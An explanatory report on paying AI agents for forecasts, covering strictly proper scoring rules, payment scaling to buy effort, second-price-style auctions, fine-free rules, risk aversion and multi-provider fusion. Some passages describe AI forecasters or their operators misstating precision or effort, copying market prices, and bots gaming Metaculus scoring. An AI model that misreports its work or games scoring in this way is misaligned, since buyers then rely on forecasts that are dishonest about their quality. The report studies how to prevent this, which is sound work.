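# Paying AI agents for forecasts: how to get truthful reports that the buyer cannot easily check

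## What it means to buy a forecast from a software agent

People and programs now buy forecasts from software agents, as firms have long bought them from weather services and consultants. A typical purchase is small. For example, a program that heats an office building pays three AI agents a few cents each to estimate tomorrow's noon temperature. Another program pays for estimates of how quickly different online translation services will respond, so that it can choose one. Each agent returns a number, usually with a confidence level, and the program acts on the numbers before anyone can know whether they are accurate. Designing payments that make honest, careful work the most profitable is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for dealings between parties with private information.

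Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues used both purchases, a temperature forecast and an estimate of an online service's delay, as examples in *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*, well before language models could do either job. This report uses their terms with small changes. The buyer is the person, platform or program that pays for an estimate (the technical papers call it the centre). The provider is the software agent that sells the estimate, together with its operator, the person or firm that chooses the agent's model, prompt and computing budget and receives the money.

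Precision, written θ, is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. A temperature forecast whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees has a variance of 4 and a precision of 0.25. If the standard deviation falls to 1 degree, the precision rises to 1. Papakonstantinou and colleagues assume that errors are unbiased and follow a bell-shaped curve, and that more precise estimates cost the provider more. In their simplest case, the provider gains precision by averaging independent estimates that each cost the same, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the cost.

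### What a provider can misstate

In the simplest kind of misreport, the agent gives a different estimate from the one it made. An agent that expects 14 degrees may report 16, perhaps because other agents are likely to report 16 and its operator does not want it to stand out.

An agent may also misstate its precision. A buyer with several estimates will usually combine them into one, weighting each by its precision. *Mechanism Design for Eliciting Probabilistic Estimates from Multiple Suppliers with Unknown Costs* (Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard rule, in which the precisions of independent estimates add up and the combined estimate is their precision-weighted average. Suppose one agent reports 14 degrees and another 18, both with a true precision of 0.25. If both state their precision truthfully, the combined estimate is 16 degrees, with a standard deviation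 of about 1.4. If the second agent instead claims a precision of 1, the combined estimate moves to 17.2 degrees, and the buyer believes the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.9 when it has actually risen to about 1.65.

A provider can also misreport the cost or effort behind a forecast. It can overstate what a good estimate costs to produce, or quote for a long research run and carry out a short one. Operators of AI agents have a reason to overstate effort, because more effort makes the forecasts more accurate. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, an analysis of a 2026 tournament for forecasting bots on that forecasting website, compared eight models at a standard and at a higher setting of reasoning effort. All eight scored better at the higher setting; OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points a question, against 4.6 at the standard setting. An earlier survey of bot makers, which *AI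 forecasting in 2026* summarises, found that the top fifteen prize winners spent about $1.40 a question and the bottom half about $0.50. That is only a correlation, but it is also consistent with effort improving accuracy. An operator who charges for the $1.40 forecast and runs the $0.50 one keeps the 90-cent difference, and the buyer cannot detect this from a single answer.

In the extreme case, the agent simply copies an existing forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its instructions. (A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a probability.) Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, but that does not remove the problem. A copied price may well be accurate, and the model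 may report it in good faith, but the buyer has paid for research that nobody did and could have read the price for free.

Economists describe a provider who would do these things as self-interested. With a software agent, that self-interest may be the operator's desire for money, the objective that training or a prompt has given the model, or both, and the two may differ. Metaculus gives the bots it enters in its own tournaments a prompt that begins "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job", although the job is fictional. Other developers have trained models for accuracy on questions with known answers. The operator always receives the payment, but it can affect the model only if the operator builds it into the prompt or the training. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model then responds as the theory assumes.

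### Why the buyer cannot simply check

Sometimes the outcome comes too late to help the buyer judge a forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test in which an agent from the start-up FutureSearch estimated the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The agent took five minutes, cost $8 in credits, cited 212 sources and gave a figure of 7%. The outcome will not be known for fourteen years, but Alexander compared the estimate with 8.8% from a rival firm's agent and 5 to 10% from a skilled human forecaster. Their agreement is some evidence that the estimate is reasonable, though all three could have relied on the same published material and repeated its mistakes.

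In other cases, nobody can establish the outcome. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give the examples of sensors in floods, glaciers and volcanoes, where nobody can independently establish the true reading, and online services whose quality changes faster than anyone can record it. Sometimes only the provider sees the outcome. If the company that estimates a service's delay also runs the service and keeps the logs, a buyer who pays based on the outcome has to rely on the company's own report of it.

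Checking a forecast may also cost more than the forecast itself. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a forecast from a human team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. No buyer will commission a human forecast every time to check one that cost a few dollars.

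A single outcome cannot prove a probability like 70% right or wrong, even if the outcome is public and known quickly. If an agent gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the agent may still have been honest and competent. So instead of verifying the report, the buyer can look for a payment rule under which the provider expects to earn the most by telling the truth.

### A payment that fails and one that works

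A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a payment. A simple rule pays the provider, in dollars, the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A provider that gave rain a probability of 0.7 would receive 70 cents if it rained and 30 cents if it stayed dry. This rule fails to encourage truthful reports, although it seems fair.

Write p for the probability that the provider believes and r for the one it reports. Its expected payment is

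p·r + (1 − p)(1 − r).

The derivative of the expected payment with respect to r is 2p − 1, which does not depend on r. If the provider's belief is 0.7, the slope is 0.4, so raising the report raises the expected payment all the way to r = 1. An honest report of 0.7 earns 58 cents on average, while a report of 1 earns 70. If the belief is below one half, the slope is negative and the best report is 0. The buyer therefore learns only which side of one half the provider's belief lies on.

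The logarithmic rule pays ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not. The expected payment becomes

p·ln r + (1 − p)·ln(1 − r),

and its derivative is

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r)).

This is positive when r is below p, zero when r = p, and negative when r is above p, so a provider that believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting 0.7.

| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected payment, obvious rule | Expected payment, logarithmic rule |
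|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | −1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

A rule like this, under which the expected payment is highest only when the provider reports its true belief, is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The guarantee of honesty assumes that the provider wants to maximize its expected payment and is indifferent to risk. Even then, the rule may not give the provider enough reason to do research. Suppose research would move its forecast from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3. Based on the table, that would raise its expected payment by 0.08 units. If the research costs more than that, the provider will skip it and honestly report 0.5, unless the buyer scales up the payments.

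Metaculus already scores bots this way. When it compares two forecasters on a question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a bot that said 0.8 against a human's 0.9 loses about 12 points. But Metaculus' software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, because their scores could be extremely negative, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst forecasts. Some bot makers also noticed that certain numeric questions could only resolve to whole numbers. They concentrated their probability on the integers and gained points without forecasting any better, and Metaculus had to convert those questions to another format.

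A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is a provider's best choice. The guarantee is strongest when honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other providers do. Honesty is dominant under the logarithmic rule because nobody else's report enters the formula. A weaker guarantee is that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is best given the others. If the buyer pays agents for matching one another, honest reporting by everyone may be an equilibrium, but so may everyone reporting 20 degrees every day. A mechanism is individually rational if a truthful provider does not expect to lose by taking part. The logarithmic rule alone is not individually rational, since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the buyer has to add a fixed fee.

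### The market in late 2026

Until recently, the best AI agents trailed the best human forecasters by a clear margin. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still led on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best model had 0.101. A Brier score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower is better.

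By July 2026, AI systems had closed or nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the institute has to extrapolate the superforecasters' level because it last collected their predictions in 2024. It acknowledges both limits and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

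Metaculus provides cleaner evidence because it compares bots with people on the same live questions. In spring 2026 a team of the ten best bots lost to a team of ten professional forecasters by 1.25 points a question over 99 questions (95% interval: a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37), compared with a loss of 20 points a year earlier. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants, though these were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, according to the Hindustan Times article. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, likens such wins to exhibition results. The evidence supports little more than the claim that AI forecasters are near the level of top humans on standard short-range questions, but that is enough for a market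 in their forecasts.

Start-ups already sell AI forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them, and that the start-up Mantic gives a large American company scenarios for how its sector might be regulated and has worked for the British government. Some firms also trade on their own forecasts. By the time of the Hindustan Times report, FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a large prediction market, and one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Since September, customers of the investing app Public have been able to have AI agents trade Kalshi contracts for them, although the customer must approve the strategy, which then runs as fixed code (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with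 Kalshi tie-up*). Prediction markets are also growing fast, and *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of the recent jump to sports.

A trader's profits are evidence of skill, since the market pays on outcomes. They are weaker evidence of the quality of the forecast a customer buys for $8, and weaker still when no market can settle the customer's question. A conditional forecast ("if this law passes, what happens to prices?") cannot be scored if the law fails. A causal forecast estimates the difference the law itself makes, and no one ever observes the world both with and without it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems markedly worse on conditional questions. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts as a product.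 The institute is now trying out causal questions in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Forecasts over several years are also hard to check, because capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to have a record.

There are four main views on how a buyer could rely on such reports. The first is to pay based on the outcome, using a strictly proper scoring rule and enough money to cover the cost of careful work. The second is to pay based on how well each report predicts what other providers say, which doesn't require an outcome. The third is to audit a few selected reports, pay or fine the providers based on the results, and rely on reputation to keep providers honest in the rest. The fourth is to build honesty into the model and test for it before anyone buys a forecast.

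## Paying on the outcome: scoring rules that buy effort, and an auction that finds the cost

Paying on the outcome works best when the outcome will soon be public and the provider gains nothing from how the buyer uses the forecast. For example, a buyer who wants a forecast of tomorrow's noon temperature doesn't need a second provider for comparison or access to the agent's model. It can publish a payment formula, wait a day and pay. A strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest report the most profitable one, but the buyer also wants the provider to put a certain amount of work into the forecast, and it usually doesn't know what that work costs. The buyer can secure the work by scaling the formula correctly, and can use an auction to find out the cost.

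### Four rules for scoring an estimate

A temperature forecast is harder to score than a chance of rain, because the temperature can take any value. The provider reports a best estimate x̂ and a precision θ̂, which define a bell-shaped density R centered at x̂. A higher claimed precision makes the peak taller and the tails thinner. A scoring rule turns the height of R at the actual temperature x into a score. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare three standard rules and a family of rules with an adjustable parameter k.

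| Rule | Score when the outcome is x | Expected score of an honest report with precision θ |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2R(x) − ∫R² | ½·√(θ/π) |
| Spherical | R(x) / √(∫R²) | (θ/4π)^(1/4) |
| Logarithmic | ln R(x) | ½·ln(θ/2π) − ½ |
| k-power | k·R(x)^(k−1) − (k−1)·∫R^k | (θ/2π)^((k−1)/2) / √k |

The integrals stop a provider from gaining just by claiming a taller peak. In the quadratic rule, for example, ∫R² grows with the claimed precision, so a provider that exaggerates loses more from this term and from its misses than it gains when it is right. The k-power rule with k = 2 is the quadratic rule.

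An honest provider's expected score rises with its precision under every rule. Each further unit of precision adds less than the one before, except in the k-power family when k exceeds 3. The buyer needs these diminishing returns to make the provider stop at a chosen precision, so k must lie between 1 and 3.

### Choosing how much work to buy

A strictly proper rule remains strictly proper if the buyer multiplies every score by a positive number α and adds a constant β. The provider's best report stays the same, but α changes how much the provider gains from extra precision, and β changes its total pay. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser used this in 2005 to get providers to put in effort as well as report truthfully.

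Let c(θ) be the provider's cost of reaching precision θ, and S(θ) its expected score when it reports honestly. Its expected profit is

U(θ) = αS(θ) + β − c(θ).

The buyer wants this to peak at a required precision θ0. Setting the derivative to zero there gives αS′(θ0) = c′(θ0), so

α = c′(θ0) / S′(θ0).

The smallest constant that still covers the provider's cost makes the expected profit at θ0 exactly zero:

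β = c(θ0) − αS(θ0).

Suppose that precision costs the provider $1 a unit and the buyer wants a precision of 1, which means a standard deviation of 1 degree. Under the logarithmic rule S′(1) is one half, so α = 2 and β is about 3.84. If e is the error in degrees, the payment in dollars simplifies to

2 + ln θ̂ − θ̂·e².

A provider that does all the work has an average squared error of 1 and an expected payment of $1, which equals its cost. If it does half the work and truthfully reports a precision of 0.5, its expected payment is 31 cents and its cost is 50 cents, so it loses 19 cents. If it does half the work but claims the full precision, its average squared error is 2, its expected payment is zero, and it loses 50 cents. If it does twice the work, it loses about 31 cents. An operator that quotes for a long research run and carries out a short one therefore loses money on average, even though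 the buyer never sees how long the run was.

The calculation depends on the buyer knowing c. If the buyer guesses too low, the provider expects a loss and declines, and if the buyer guesses too high, it pays for more precision than it wanted.

### An auction for the cost

Papakonstantinou and colleagues designed a two-stage mechanism for a buyer that knows nothing about the providers' costs. It resembles a second-price auction, in which a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins, but a rival's bid sets the price.

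The buyer announces θ0 and asks at least two providers for their cost functions, though in practice it needs only each provider's cost at θ0 and the slope of the cost curve there. The provider with the lowest reported cost at θ0 wins. The buyer then computes α and β from the second-lowest bid and announces the resulting payment rule. The winner reports its estimate and precision, and the buyer pays when the outcome is known.

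This works because α and β make the expected payment, plotted against precision, touch the runner-up's reported cost curve at θ0 with the same slope. The payment curve bends downwards because of the diminishing return, while the cost curve is straight or bends upwards, so the payment is below the runner-up's reported cost at every other precision.

Suppose two providers have costs of $1.00 and $1.50 per unit of precision, with θ0 = 1. If the more expensive provider bids 90 cents to win the job, the buyer scales the payment to the other provider's $1.00. The payment curve then never rises above the $1.00 cost line, so it stays below the winner's true cost at any amount of work. Under the logarithmic rule, the winner's smallest possible loss is 41 cents, which it gets by delivering a precision of 0.67.

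The cheaper provider gains nothing by exaggerating either. A bid of $1.40 leaves its payment unchanged, because the formula does not include its bid, and a bid of $1.60 loses it a profitable job. A truthful bid is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another bid and sometimes better. The proof requires that the providers' cost curves do not cross.

The winner also delivers at least the required precision. At θ0, one more unit of precision raises the expected payment by $1.50, the runner-up's rate, but costs the winner only $1.00. The winner therefore adds precision beyond θ0 until the increase in expected payment from another unit falls to the cost of that unit.

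How far it continues depends on the scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule as a limiting case, every expected score in the table rises with some power a of the precision: ½ for the quadratic rule, ¼ for the spherical, (k−1)/2 for the k-power and 0 for the logarithmic. If c1 and c2 are the lowest and second-lowest costs per unit, extra precision earns the winner c2·(θ0/θ)^(1−a) a unit and costs it c1. The two are equal at

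θ* = θ0·(c2/c1)^(1/(1−a)).

Adding up the payment to that point gives an expected total of

c2·θ0·[1 + ((c2/c1)^(a/(1−a)) − 1)/a],

which becomes c2·θ0·[1 + ln(c2/c1)] for the logarithmic rule. In the k-power case the exponent a/(1−a) equals (k−1)/(3−k). The preprint by Papakonstantinou and colleagues has (k−1)/2 in that place, which must be a misprint, because k = 2 would then fail to return the quadratic rule's payment.

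For costs of $1.00 and $1.50 the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Precision delivered | Expected payment | Chance that the honest winner owes the buyer money | Lowest possible payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.50 | $2.11 | 12% | no limit |
| k-power, k = 1.2 | 1.57 | $2.19 | 14% | about −$16.60 |
| Spherical | 1.72 | $2.37 | 21% | −$4.50 |
| Quadratic | 2.25 | $3.00 | 22% | −$6.00 |

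A buyer that knew the costs could have paid $1.00 for a precision of 1. Because it doesn't know them, it has to pay at least the runner-up's $1.50. Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues call the extra 50 cents the information rent in *A Truthful Two-Stage Mechanism for Eliciting Probabilistic Estimates with Unknown Costs*. Any payment above $1.50 is for precision beyond the requirement. The model assumes the buyer gains nothing from this surplus precision, which is a harsh assumption, since many buyers could use a sharper forecast. The logarithmic rule produces the least surplus precision because its reward for extra precision diminishes fastest.

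Requesting less precision than the buyer wants can lower the payment, but it would make truthful bidding unsafe. If the buyer in the example requested a precision of 0.67 under the logarithmic rule, the winner would deliver exactly 1 and the expected payment would fall to $1.41. But the buyer can only work out how far to lower the request by using the winner's own bid, so that bid would then affect the winner's payment.

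### What competition saves

Papakonstantinou and colleagues simulated the auction with 2 to 20 providers and a required precision of 1. They drew each provider's cost per unit at random between 1 and 2 and ran the auction a million times for each number of providers. The average payment fell towards 1 as the number of providers increased. For every number of providers, the buyer paid the most under the quadratic rule, less under the spherical rule and the least under the logarithmic rule.

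The fall occurs because the two lowest costs drop and move closer together as providers are added. With two providers, they average 1.33 and 1.67, and the payment formulas give averages of about 2.06 under the logarithmic rule, 2.22 under the spherical and 2.62 under the quadratic. With twenty providers, the two lowest costs average 1.05 and 1.10. The information rent shrinks to about 0.05, and the winner has little reason to overshoot because the two costs are nearly equal.

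In a simulation with ten providers, the mean and variance of payments under the k-power rule came close to those under the logarithmic rule as k approached 1. At k = 1.5, the mean matched that of the spherical rule, but the variance did not. The simulated providers calculate perfectly and care only about expected profit, so the results show what a buyer would pay if the theory held. They are not evidence that real providers behave this way.

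### Providers that cannot pay fines

The mechanism is individually rational only on average. In the worked example, an honest, careful winner under the logarithmic rule owes the buyer money about one time in eight. An unlucky error of 2 degrees costs it $5.39 on a job with an expected profit of 61 cents. An AI agent that sells $2 forecasts may be backed only by a prepaid account, which its operator can abandon instead of paying.

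Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who designed the auction, first recommended the spherical rule for handling this, because its payments are only slightly higher than the logarithmic rule's and its fines have a limit. In a later paper they preferred the k-power rule with k = 1.2, which keeps the mean and variance of payments close to the logarithmic rule's, though they call the exact value somewhat arbitrary. The spherical rule looks better for operators with little capital. In the worked example, it costs the buyer 18 cents more per forecast and cuts the largest fine by about $12.

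A buyer might instead pay zero whenever the formula gives a negative number, but a provider could then expect to earn more by exaggerating its precision, because it would no longer be fined for confident forecasts that miss. Under the formula 2 + ln θ̂ − θ̂·e², with negative payments replaced by zero, a provider with a true precision of 1 expects $1.26 if it reports 1 and $1.53 if it reports 4.

Raising β until no payment is negative keeps the reports honest but spoils the auction. Suppose the buyer uses the spherical rule, and the provider with costs of $1.50 underbids the one with costs of $1.00. Without the increase in β, the underbidder would expect to lose 38 cents. With the scaling set by the $1.00 bid, the buyer has to add $3.00 to each payment to keep it from going negative, so the same underbid now earns an expected $2.62. Every provider then wants to win however low it has to bid,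 and the buyer can no longer tell from the bids which one has the lowest costs.

Two common commercial arrangements can make the fines manageable without removing them. The first is for the buyer to hold a deposit. In the example, $4.50 is enough for the spherical rule, but no deposit can cover every possible fine under the logarithmic rule. The second is for operators to spread the risk over many sales. If the winner under the logarithmic rule sold a hundred such forecasts with independent errors, it would expect to earn about $61 in total and would lose money on about one batch in two hundred. This protection depends on the errors being independent, which they are not if a hundred temperature forecasts all miss the same cold front.

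### Rules with no fines at all

Other economists and computer scientists start by ruling out fines, then look for the best scoring rule that remains. Papireddygari and Waggoner, in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022), derive the lowest payments that make a provider do its research when no payment may be negative.

The buyer has to pay more for research when it cannot fine the provider. In the earlier example, research would move the provider's forecast from 50% to either 70% or 30%. If that research costs 10 cents and fines are possible, the buyer can offer a 25-cent bet on the event. The provider picks a side, gains 25 cents if it is right and pays 25 cents if it is wrong. A guess earns nothing on average, while an informed choice earns 10 cents, which just covers the research. Without fines, the cheapest offer that still covers the research is 50 cents for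 the right side and nothing for the wrong one. An informed provider then expects 35 cents and a guesser 25, so the difference is again 10 cents. The buyer now pays an average of 35 cents for research that costs 10, because it cannot avoid paying the 25 cents that a guesser would also earn.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) fixes the budget instead. Every payment must lie between 0 and 1, and the buyer wants the rule under which research raises the provider's expected payment the most. That rule makes research worthwhile over the widest range of costs, so it suits a buyer that does not know the provider's cost.

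Their argument uses the function u(r), the payment that an honest provider expects when its belief is r. Proper scoring rules are the ones for which u is convex, meaning that it is straight or bends upwards. The gain from research is the average of u over the beliefs that research might produce, minus u at the belief the provider started with. A buyer should therefore concentrate all the bending at the starting belief. Li and colleagues prove that, when a provider reports a single average or probability, the best u is V-shaped with its point there. If μ is the starting belief, the largest possible gain is

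E[max(r − μ, 0)] / max(μ, 1 − μ),

where E stands for the average over the beliefs that research might produce.

In the example with 50%, 70% and 30%, the formula gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With a budget of $1, the V-shaped rule therefore makes research worthwhile if it costs up to 20 cents, compared with 4 cents for the quadratic rule in the form 1 − (x − r)². The ratio between these two limits grows as research becomes less informative, and Li and colleagues prove that it has no upper bound.

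The buyer gives up information for this. At a starting belief of one half, the V-shaped rule pays $1 if the outcome the provider called more likely happens and nothing otherwise, so reports of 60% and 99% earn the same. A truthful report maximizes the provider's expected payment, but so does any other report on the same side of one half. Mixing in a little of the quadratic rule makes the truth the only best report. With a tenth of the weight on the quadratic rule, research is still worthwhile if it costs up to 18.4 cents, but a provider that believes 70% and reports 90% loses less than half a cent on average, which is a weak guarantee for a buyer who needs the exact probability.

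The V-shaped rule also requires the buyer to know the provider's starting belief. Li and colleagues prove that if the buyer does not, the quadratic rule's worst-case gain is still at least 1/32 of the best that any bounded rule could guarantee. This bound is mostly of theoretical interest, although it rules out any bounded rule with a far better guarantee across all starting beliefs.

Their result for several questions at once is more useful to bulk buyers of forecasts. Suppose one research run covers ten even-odds questions and has an independent one-in-ten chance of settling each. Averaging the scores rewards the run with only 5 cents per dollar of budget. If the provider may instead choose, after its research, the one question on which the buyer will score it, the reward is about 33 cents, because the run has a 65% chance of settling at least one question. This gap widens as the number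 of questions grows.

### When the provider chooses how hard to work

In these examples the agent either does the research or doesn't, but an operator can usually set an agent's computing budget to any level. Wu's *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (2024) is closer to the temperature purchase. In Wu's model, the provider privately chooses how precisely to estimate a continuous quantity, and every payment lies between 0 and a fixed budget. According to the summary in Liu and Saona's *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the rule that induces the most precision pays the whole budget if the estimate is close enough to the outcome and nothing otherwise.

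With a $1 prize for coming within 1 degree, a provider that reduces its standard deviation from 2 degrees to 1 raises its expected payment from 38 cents to 68. The provider never pays a fine, and the rule is easy to explain to an operator. But the rule does not reveal the provider's precision. In Wu's model, a separate report of precision would be cheap talk, meaning that the provider could claim any precision without penalty and the buyer would have no reason to believe it. A buyer that wants to weight several estimates by their precisions would have to get the precisions from another source.

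Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, assume that the buyer knows only a set of possible kinds of research and wants the best guarantee across all of them. If the set contains one known kind, a generalised V shape is again optimal. For a finite set, they give an efficient algorithm for finding the best rule. They then consider a provider that gathers evidence indefinitely, with each new piece changing its belief less. Among smooth rules, the quadratic rule is optimal for a general version of this problem, and the logarithmic rule is optimal when the provider estimates a coin's bias from repeated flips.

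This gives a reason beyond convenience to use the familiar rules, but it does not help an operator who cannot pay fines. Chen and Yu limit the payment that an honest provider expects, but not individual payments, so the logarithmic rule meets their condition and can still produce an unlimited fine.

In a chapter of Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg also study a provider that learns from coin flips. The provider pays a fixed price for each flip and decides after each one whether to continue, much as an AI agent might decide whether to run another search. For each scoring rule, they compute an index of the error left in the forecast when the provider stops, and they find the rule with the smallest index. The result holds in the limit as the price of a flip approaches zero. That may be a reasonable approximation for an agent whose searches each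 cost a fraction of a cent, but not for one that has to buy an expensive dataset.

So the best rule depends on how the provider learns. A buyer whose providers either run a fixed piece of research or skip it should use a rule that is close to V-shaped, and one whose providers refine their estimates step by step has better reason to use the quadratic or logarithmic rule. All of these models have a single provider, and none finds the cheapest of several providers and holds it to a stated precision, as the auction does. Li and colleagues mention a partial substitute from later work by Hartline and others. When a provider's cost is private, the buyer can gain by letting the provider choose among several V-shaped rules.

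### Providers that dislike risk

Everything so far assumes that the provider cares only about its average payment. Liu and Saona show how the quadratic rule fails without that assumption. Suppose the buyer pays 100·[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability that a project succeeds and x is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An analyst that believes success has a 75% chance would earn 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure by reporting honestly, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% would earn it 75 for certain. If it dislikes risk strongly enough, it will prefer the certain 75 and report 50% instead of what it believes.

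If the buyer knows how risk-averse the provider is, it can correct the payments. Liu and Saona assume exponential utility, a standard model in which one number, written ρ here, measures the dislike of risk and does not change with the provider's wealth. Take a rule whose payments s lie between 0 and 1 and which is proper for a provider that ignores risk. Paying

−(1/ρ)·ln[1 − (1 − e^(−ρ))·s]

instead makes honesty optimal for the risk-averse provider. The new payments cancel the curvature of its utility, so that it ranks its possible reports exactly as a risk-neutral provider would under the original rule. They also stay between 0 and 1.

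If the buyer does not know ρ, fixed payments can reveal only whether the provider's belief is above or below one half. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from special treatment of reports of exactly 0% or 100%, only two kinds of rule keep honesty optimal at every degree of risk aversion. One ignores the report. The other pays a higher fixed amount if the outcome the provider called more likely occurs and a lower one if it does not.

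Lotteries avoid this limit, as Lambert showed in 2011. The buyer treats the score as a chance of winning a fixed prize, so a score of 0.8 gives the provider an 80% chance of $1. Because the only possible payments are $1 and nothing, any provider that prefers $1 wants the highest chance of getting it, however much it dislikes risk. Under a strictly proper rule, it gets that chance by reporting its exact belief. A program can run the lottery for almost nothing if both sides trust the random draw.

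The lottery keeps the report truthful, but the provider still has to decide whether research is worth its cost. Liu and Saona consider research that moves a belief from 50% to either 75% or 25%, with a payment of 1 for the right side and 0 for the wrong one. This is the strongest incentive that bounded payments allow when the starting belief is 50%. A risk-neutral provider does the research if it costs up to 0.25. With moderate risk aversion (ρ = ln 2, or about 0.69), the limit rises slightly to 0.263, since better information also makes the payment less uncertain. At ρ = 5 the limit is about 0.14, and it approaches zero as ρ increases further, because the research still leaves a one-in-four chance of being paid nothing.

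## What the buyer must assume about providers' costs and capabilities

The single-provider auction assumes that any bidder could reach the required precision if it spent enough. Many AI agents probably could not. Once an agent has read the available sources and run its model several times, more computing may barely reduce its errors. If their standard deviation stays at 1.4 degrees and the buyer needs 0.77, the buyer must buy estimates from several providers and combine them. A mechanism exists for this, but it keeps providers honest only if their cost curves have the right shape. The combined estimate will also be as precise as the buyer believes only if the providers make different mistakes.

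### Combining providers that are too weak alone

Papakonstantinou and colleagues presented a mechanism at a 2009 workshop for the case where each provider's cost curve and maximum precision are private.

1. The buyer asks all N providers for their cost curves, shortlists the M cheapest and rejects the rest. M must be smaller than N, because the cheapest rejected bid sets the price for everyone on the shortlist.
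2. The buyer picks a shortlisted provider at random and asks for its maximum precision.
3. The buyer offers that provider a strictly proper scoring rule. It calculates α and β as in the single-provider auction, but from the cheapest rejected bid and at the provider's own stated maximum.
4. The buyer subtracts the stated maximum from the precision it still needs. If it needs more, it picks another provider from the shortlist.
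5. The chosen providers report their estimates. The buyer fuses them, weighting each by its precision, and pays each provider when the outcome is known.

For example, suppose four providers have costs of $1.00, $1.20, $1.40 and $1.60 per unit of precision. The buyer wants a precision of 1 and shortlists the three cheapest, so the $1.60 bid sets the price. The buyer happens to approach the $1.20 provider first, which states a maximum precision of 0.6, and then the $1.00 provider, which states 0.5. The total is 1.1, so the buyer stops. An honest provider's expected payment is the price multiplied by its precision. If both are honest, the $1.20 provider expects a payment of 96 cents and a profit of 24 cents, and the $1.00 provider expects a payment of 80 cents and a profit of 30 cents. The fused estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.95 degrees.

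A shortlisted provider earns the same margin on every unit of precision, so it wants to sell as much as it can and has no reason to understate its maximum precision. Overstating the maximum doesn't help it either. Under the logarithmic rule, if the $1.00 provider claimed a maximum of 0.8 instead of 0.5, its expected payment would fall from 80 cents to 68, even if it later reported the precision it had actually reached. Honesty remains a dominant strategy, as in the single-provider auction.

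Papakonstantinou and colleagues show that small changes to these rules would give providers a reason to lie. For example, the buyer must pay even if the shortlist runs out before the total reaches the required precision. Suppose the price is $1.60, the buyer needs a precision of 1, and the only two shortlisted providers can each reach 0.4. If the buyer paid nothing for a shortfall, a provider with a cost of $1.20 per unit could claim 0.6, bring the apparent total to 1 and expect a profit of 9 cents. It would earn nothing by telling the truth. When the buyer pays in either case, the provider can expect 16 cents from telling the truth, compared with 9 from lying.

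The order in the second stage must be random for a similar reason. If the buyer approached the cheapest bidders first, providers would understate their costs to move up the queue. The buyer may split the providers into groups and hold a separate first stage for each, but rejected bidders must not return in a later group. If they could, a provider might overstate its cost, lose in its first group and win in the next at a higher price.

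Papakonstantinou and colleagues simulated seven providers and a required precision of 1.7. They drew costs per unit at random between 1 and 2 and maximum precisions between 0 and 1. They ran the simulation ten million times for each way of forming the shortlist. The chance of reaching 1.7 depended only on how many providers the buyer shortlisted. Their formulas give the following values when all seven bid in one round.

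| Providers shortlisted | Average price per unit | Chance of reaching 1.7 | Expected total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 4.5% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 35% | 2.22 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 69% | 2.93 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 89% | 3.42 |
| 6 | 1.88 | 97% | 3.77 |

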